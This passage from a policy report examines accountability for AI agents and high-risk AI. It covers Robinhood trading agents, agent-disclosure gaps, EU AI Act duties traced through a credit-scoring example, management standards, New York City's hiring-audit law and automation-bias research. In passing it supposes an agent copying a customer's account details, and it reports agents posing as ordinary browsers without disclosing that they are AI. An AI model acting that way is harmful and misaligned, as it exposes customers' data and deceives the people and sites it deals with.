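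Its fourth theme is the responsibility of users, who should know what an agent can do and how to use it properly. In its disclosures, Robinhood tells customers to review the account and make sure the agent works as intended, but gives them little way to check the agent other than by watching its trades. In November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator proposed separate guidelines on AI risk that would cover agents at banks, brokers and other financial institutions, and would put more of the work on the institution.

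### Privacy, cost and control of the records

A full log of a trading agent might reveal a customer's wealth, debts, worries about a job, and plans for future trades. Those plans are also worth money. A broker, an AI company, or a thief who stole the logs might see, for example, that 10,000 agents were waiting to sell a share at $50, which other investors wouldn't know.

The companies can keep their records separate and still make them useful. Robinhood could store a fingerprint of the customer's instruction instead of the text. The fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the text and a random number. The random number prevents anyone from recovering a short instruction by guessing. In a dispute, the customer would reveal the text and the number, and Robinhood would compute the code again. A match would show that nobody had altered the instruction since the trade. The AI application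 would have to create the fingerprint at the time of the trade, which is a reason to make it part of a shared standard.

Storage would cost very little. At two kilobytes per tool use, recording 30 million a day would take 60 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Full conversations might take 50 times as much, which a large broker could still afford. Staff to review the records would cost more. If monitoring flagged one use in 10,000, people would have to review 3,000 a day. At five minutes each, that would take 250 hours, or more than 30 full-time reviewers. A broker could reduce the reviews by flagging only orders, but it would then miss an agent that copied the customer's account details.

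Identifiers could also strengthen the companies that already dominate the market. If brokers accepted only agents with certificates from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, a small developer would need a rival's permission to reach customers, and people who run their own models would lose access. Chan and colleagues consider this concentration of power and the risk to privacy serious drawbacks of their proposals. An open standard with several independent certifiers would reduce the danger. Identifying the responsible person instead of the software company would also help, because that person could then change agents freely. Friedman and Resnick's proposal of once-only names for online markets took this approach.

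Requirements should also depend on what is at stake. An agent that only reads share prices hardly needs an identifier traceable to a named person. The case for requiring one is much stronger if the agent places orders, and stronger still if it can lose more than its owner deposited.

### What developers disclose about their agents

Customers who have to answer for an agent need to know how well its developer has tested it. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer, Kolt and colleagues published in February 2026, shows that little of this information is public. It covers 30 prominent agents and 45 kinds of information about each, from the underlying model to safety testing. The researchers found no information for 198 of the 1,350 entries, mostly those on safety and on how agents interact with websites and other people.

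Developers describe what their agents can do much more fully than how they might fail. For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no testing by outsiders. Of the 13 agents that worked with a very high degree of autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

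Robinhood's list of compatible applications includes Codex and Claude Code, so some of its customers chose agents with relatively good documentation. But both are primarily tools for writing software, and a test of whether an agent wrongly deletes files helps a customer only a little in judging how it will handle a falling share price.

For 21 agents, the researchers also found no documentation that the agent told other people by default that it was an AI. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. Some agents presented themselves to websites as ordinary browsers, so a site's owner couldn't easily tell them from human visitors.

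The index describes agents as they were at the end of 2025, before Robinhood's launch and several generations of models ago. It also records only what developers publish, so it may miss good tests whose results a company keeps private. But private results don't help a customer choose between GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 4.8. Robinhood already decides which models appear in its app, and it could require developers to publish tests of how their models handle orders, ambiguous instructions and hidden text before it offers those models.

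## The EU AI Act and voluntary management standards

In most markets, the developer of an AI system can keep its test results private. The European Union's AI Act limits that freedom for the uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists many of these uses, including software that assesses whether a person is creditworthy. It does not list software that trades shares, sets rents, buys houses or answers customers' questions, so those systems face far fewer requirements. For example, a customer-service chatbot has to make clear that it is a machine, but the Act doesn't require its answers about refunds to be accurate.

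The AI Act's main duties on credit scoring will apply only from December 2027, so nobody can yet measure how well they work. Related evidence is available from New York City, which has enforced a comparable law on hiring software since 2023, and from the many tests of whether people catch a computer's mistakes.

### A credit score on its way to the bank

Suppose a developer in Lyon sells a scoring system to a bank in Leipzig, which lends to people who score 640 or more. The bank refuses an €8,000 loan to an applicant who scores 612. The Act calls the developer the "provider" and the bank the "deployer", though a bank that builds its own system is both.

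Under Article 9, the developer must manage the system's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout its life. It has to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to the copy published by DATUREX, a data protection firm in Dresden. For a credit-scoring system, the developer might decide that in every age group no more than 5 per cent of past borrowers who repaid may score below 640. If 9 per cent of the under-25s who repaid score below 640, the system fails, and the developer can't quietly decide afterwards that 9 per cent is acceptable. However, the Act doesn't set the threshold, so the developer could have chosen 10 per cent at the start.

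The developer also has to write instructions for the bank that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations, and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. For credit scoring, the developer then checks its own compliance, so no outside body has to examine the system before the bank can buy it.

| Duty | Articles | Who carries it out | Property it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
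| Risk management and testing | 9 | Developer | Predictability of behaviour |
| Automatic logs | 12, 19, 26 | Developer builds them, both keep them | Reviewability |
| Instructions for use | 13 | Developer | Transparency to the bank |
| Human oversight | 14, 26 | Developer designs it, bank supplies the staff | Alignability |
| Quality management | 17 | Developer | Reviewability |
| Assessment of effects on people's rights | 27 | Bank | Predictability of effect, for its own applicants |
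| Post-market monitoring | 72 | Developer, with information from the bank | Predictability of behaviour |
| Serious-incident reports | 73 | Developer, once it or the bank finds an incident | Transparency to regulators |
| Explanation of a decision | 86 | Bank | Transparency to the applicant |

Quality management means written procedures for design, testing, data and responsibility. Post-market monitoring means the developer keeps collecting evidence about how the system performs after sale.

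These duties apply to one system or one bank at a time, so they may not reveal an error that ten banks share because they license the same scoring model.

### Logs, incidents and the bank's own duties

*Article 12*, as reproduced by RGPD, requires the logs to help identify risks and substantial changes, help the developer with post-market monitoring, and help the bank monitor the system in use. The Act specifies the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It doesn't list the fields a credit log must contain, so a developer could leave out something a reviewer would need, such as the model version.

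The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for a model that predicts default within two years, because the bank would delete the predictions before it could compare them with the results. EU financial law also governs the bank's records and may require it to keep them longer.

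A complete system log can still leave out what the staff did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight, which a list of inputs, outputs and errors does not capture. In Leipzig, the log might show a score of 612 and a refusal eight seconds later, but not whether the loan officer opened the file.

The bank must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also monitor the system, though it can meet this duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law. If the bank has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and tell the developer and the regulator. Before first use, it must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. Most private firms don't have this last duty, but Smuha's *Introductory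 Note to Regulation 2024/1689* points out that it applies to those using creditworthiness systems.

The most likely serious incident with a credit score is a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights, such as a ban on discrimination. Once the developer or the bank becomes aware of a serious incident, the developer generally has up to 15 days to report it. But discrimination may be visible only across thousands of decisions. If neither firm compares groups of applicants, both may remain unaware of it, in which case the 15-day period does not start.

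A bank can also take on the developer's duties by accident. If it buys a general-purpose language model to draft letters and then uses it to score loan applications, the change of purpose makes the bank the provider of a high-risk system. The original developer normally has to supply documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, but under the 2026 amendments it owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. Banks should therefore read a model's terms before using it for a new purpose.

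### What the refused applicant can learn

The bank must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. Under Article 86, people whom a decision significantly harms can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the deployer must give this explanation even if a person took part in the decision.

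European data protection law already gives some applicants a similar right. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of which personal data the assessment had used and how. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be.

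Such an explanation could be quite useful to the applicant in Leipzig. If the system deducts two points for each percentage point of card limits in use, the bank could explain that using 14 percentage points less would have raised the score from 612 to 640. A US refusal letter has to give the main reasons but doesn't have to include how much such a change would have raised the score.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive adds a right to an explanation and a human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer. Member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026, so many borrowers should not have to wait for the AI Act.

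### When the duties apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act's timetable just before its main duties were due to start.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 6 to 27, for uses in Annex III such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 6 to 27, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
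| Articles 72, 73 and 86 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The duties on post-market monitoring, incident reports and explanations have therefore formally applied since August 2026, according to the copy of Article 113 in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But Article 111 exempts operators of high-risk systems introduced before the December 2027 date unless a system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Read together, the two articles mean that the applicant in Leipzig does not yet have a right to an explanation under the AI Act.

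The exemption could last a long time. It depends on when the developer sold or introduced the first unit of a given type and model, so a developer could sell a system to one bank in November 2027 and the same design to other banks for years under the exemption. Lenders often refit their models to data on newer borrowers, and the amendments leave unclear whether changing a model's weights but not its formula counts as a significant change of design. If it does, developers have a reason to put off improvements; otherwise, a system could remain exempt after many rounds of refitting.

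The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. A developer that follows a "harmonised" standard, one the EU has listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines of April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable its research service updated in October 2026.

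One standard, EN 18286, is finished. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems. The EU listed it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A week later, the other standards were still in development, including those on risk management, logging and human oversight.

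EN 18286 will help the developer in Lyon more than a bank that builds its own score, because under the Act a bank that follows financial governance rules already meets most of its quality management duty. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for post-market monitoring. If it publishes them on that date, developers will have three months to apply them before the main duties begin.

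### Three voluntary standards

Firms that don't want to wait, or that work outside the EU, can adopt voluntary standards.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. The organisation has to adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and event logs. The organisation has to justify any controls it leaves out.

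An outside auditor can certify the organisation against ISO/IEC 42001. The auditor usually examines the documents first and then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Because the EU has not listed ISO/IEC 42001 as a harmonised standard, a certificate gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

The US standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups the work into four functions:

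- Govern, which covers policies and responsibilities.
- Map, which covers the system's purpose and whom it could affect.
- Measure, which covers tests and other evidence.
- Manage, which covers the decision about what to do with each risk.

The Leipzig bank could use Map to identify young applicants with short credit histories, Measure to find the error rate for that group, and Manage to decide whether to raise their scores or send their files to staff. NIST doesn't certify firms that use the framework. The framework also doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so two banks could follow it faithfully and accept very different levels of risk.

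IEEE 7001 deals only with transparency. IEEE published the final version in 2022 and kept the draft's separate 0-to-5 scale for each audience. A system reaches level 1 for users if it comes with good written information. At level 3, users can ask for a brief explanation of what the system has just done, and at level 4, they can ask what it would do in another situation.

If the Leipzig loan officer can find out from the scoring system why the applicant scored 612, the system may meet level 3 for users. If the officer can also find out what the score would be after the applicant paid off a credit card, it may meet level 4. For investigators, the higher levels require records of the system's decisions and the reasons for them. A buyer can write the levels it wants into a contract before the developer starts work. Meeting the standard does not show that a well-explained score is accurate.

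### What a certificate doesn't measure

Suppose the Lyon developer and a rival both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. In a test on past borrowers who repaid, the Lyon system scores 4 per cent of them below 640, and the rival's scores 12 per cent below it. Out of 1,000 similar applicants who would repay, the Lyon system would refuse 40 and the rival's 120. The two certificates would look the same, because the auditor checked how each company manages its work, not how many good borrowers its system refuses.

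A test result, however, can become outdated. The 4 per cent result applies only to one version of the system and one set of borrowers. If a credit bureau changes how it records missed payments in June, a test from March won't show the effect. A well-run management system should lead someone to notice the change and repeat the test.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not guarantee that an AI agent will price goods well, so a buyer who wants to know whether it will needs test results for that agent. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certification. About two months later, its AI agent was running an experimental shop and selling tungsten cubes at a loss, though the shop was probably outside the certificate's scope.

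The AI Act requires both a management system (Article 17) and tests of the product (Article 9), but the only harmonised standard so far covers management. A developer can follow an EU-approved method for organising its tests, but not for deciding how accurate a credit score has to be.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city.

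The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 28 ÷ 40, or 0.7. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, though the employer may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

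For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. The students found audit reports for fewer than 5 per cent of the employers (18 reports), and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law, since some probably used no such tool. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets this definition, and an employer that concludes its managers have the final say does not have to publish anything. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law or exempt.

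Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in such audits for *Auditing Work* (2024). They found that the law left too much unclear, including which tools it covered and who counted as an independent auditor. Auditors, software vendors and employers had to settle these questions among themselves.

The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools in two years. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. When the staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, three quarters of their calls didn't reach the right department.

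The comptroller's findings suggest that better enforcement would help. Complaints are a poor way to find violations, because candidates who have received no notice may not know that software was involved. Inspectors could instead ask employers which tools they use and request the audits. The difference between one case and 17 suggests that trained reviewers can find much more in the same public material.

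Wright and colleagues concluded that the law gave employers too much discretion over whether it applied to them, a problem that better inspections wouldn't fix. The AI Act leaves less discretion over credit scoring, because whether it applies depends on what the developer intended the system for. A developer can argue that some systems listed in Annex III pose no significant risk, but not if they profile people, as credit scoring does. A credit-scoring system also stays on the list when a human is involved in the final decision.

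The penalties also differ. New York City can fine an employer $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and the total can grow daily. The EU's maximum fine for most breaches by developers and deployers is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. A high maximum matters only if someone checks compliance, and the EU delayed its requirements partly because member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would do so.

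### Whether human overseers catch errors

The Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, spot unexpected results, and override or stop them. The European Commission's *Article 14* also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. The evidence on whether people can do this oversight well is not encouraging.

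The closest test to the Leipzig bank's case comes from the Commission's research centre. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany make lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals followed a discriminatory system as often as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the system.

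Errors of fact can also be hard to catch. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group classified about 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy much more than inexperience did.

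Better software may make people less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua studied 181 recruiters who assessed job applications with AI advice of varying quality. Those who believed they had a very good system put in less effort and made worse decisions than those with a weaker one.

A review that catches errors can still introduce more errors than it corrects. Suppose a system gets two in every 100 loan decisions wrong. An officer who reviews all 100 corrects one of the two errors but also reverses 5 per cent of the 98 correct decisions. That adds about five errors, so the total rises from two to about six. At this catch rate, the review reduces errors only if the officer reverses fewer than about 1 per cent of the correct decisions.

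This problem seems to be common. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. But when people alone were better than the AI at a task, the combination tended to beat both.

The last finding is the best argument for keeping a loan officer. The officer may know that the applicant started a better-paid job last week, which isn't yet in the credit file. A person can also notice that an income of €900,000 is probably a typing error. These are reasons to send the officer unusual cases and new information, but not to have the officer approve every score from the same file the system used.

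Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think first, for instance by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. Explanations alone were less effective at reducing this reliance. Participants liked the more effective designs least, so a bank that chose software by asking its staff might reject them.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for dividing responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the developer of an AI system and the firm that uses it. When a bank uses a system, for example, the developer has to enable the bank's staff to be aware of automation bias, but the bank controls many of its causes, such as how many files an officer has to clear in an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that technical standards draw on research into how people use AI, and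 that both firms be responsible for the result.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that they can make a faulty system look safe and let its operators shift the blame to the person overseeing it. He would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before using an algorithm.

A bank could cheaply test whether its officers improve on the system's scores. Each month, it could mix 50 test files with deliberately wrong scores and 50 with correct ones into the officers' normal work, then remove them before anyone received a decision. The bank would count how often the officers caught the wrong scores and how often they mistakenly overturned the correct ones. The Act requires that officers have the power to override the system, but sets no minimum for how often they catch its mistakes.

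### What compliance costs

Businesses object that compliance is expensive, especially for small developers. The Commission estimates that certain high-risk systems each cost an extra €23,850 to €40,400 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). Another common figure is about €29,300 per system a year, which was still used in October (송, 2026, *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*).

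The second figure matches an estimate that Andrea Renda and colleagues made for the Commission in 2021, before the Act was final.

| Requirement | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The study assumed a system that cost €170,000 to develop, so the total is about 17 per cent of that. A firm without a quality management system would also pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. For a small firm with a single product, the quality management system is by far the largest cost.

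The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, used the study to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Renda and his colleagues replied that the estimate applied the 17 per cent to far too many systems. The Commission expected only 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems to be high-risk. The estimate also assumed that firms did none of the required work already, whereas a bank already tests its models and keeps records because financial supervisors expect it to.

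All these figures are forecasts, and nobody will know the actual cost until firms have complied for a year or two. Legislators accepted in the 2026 amendments that the burden had been heavier than expected. Raposo (2026) objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and mainly gave more time, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems.

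The cost per decision depends heavily on how many applications a system scores. If a system scores 100,000 applications a year, €29,300 a year adds 29 cents to each, which is trivial next to the loss on a bad loan. A lender with its own system and only 500 applications a year would spend almost €59 extra on each, and would have a good reason to rent a score from a large developer instead.

The amendments let smaller firms use a simplified form for technical documentation and keep their quality management in proportion to their size. These firms still have to test the system thoroughly. A small lender's errors are harder to find because it has fewer loans to learn from.
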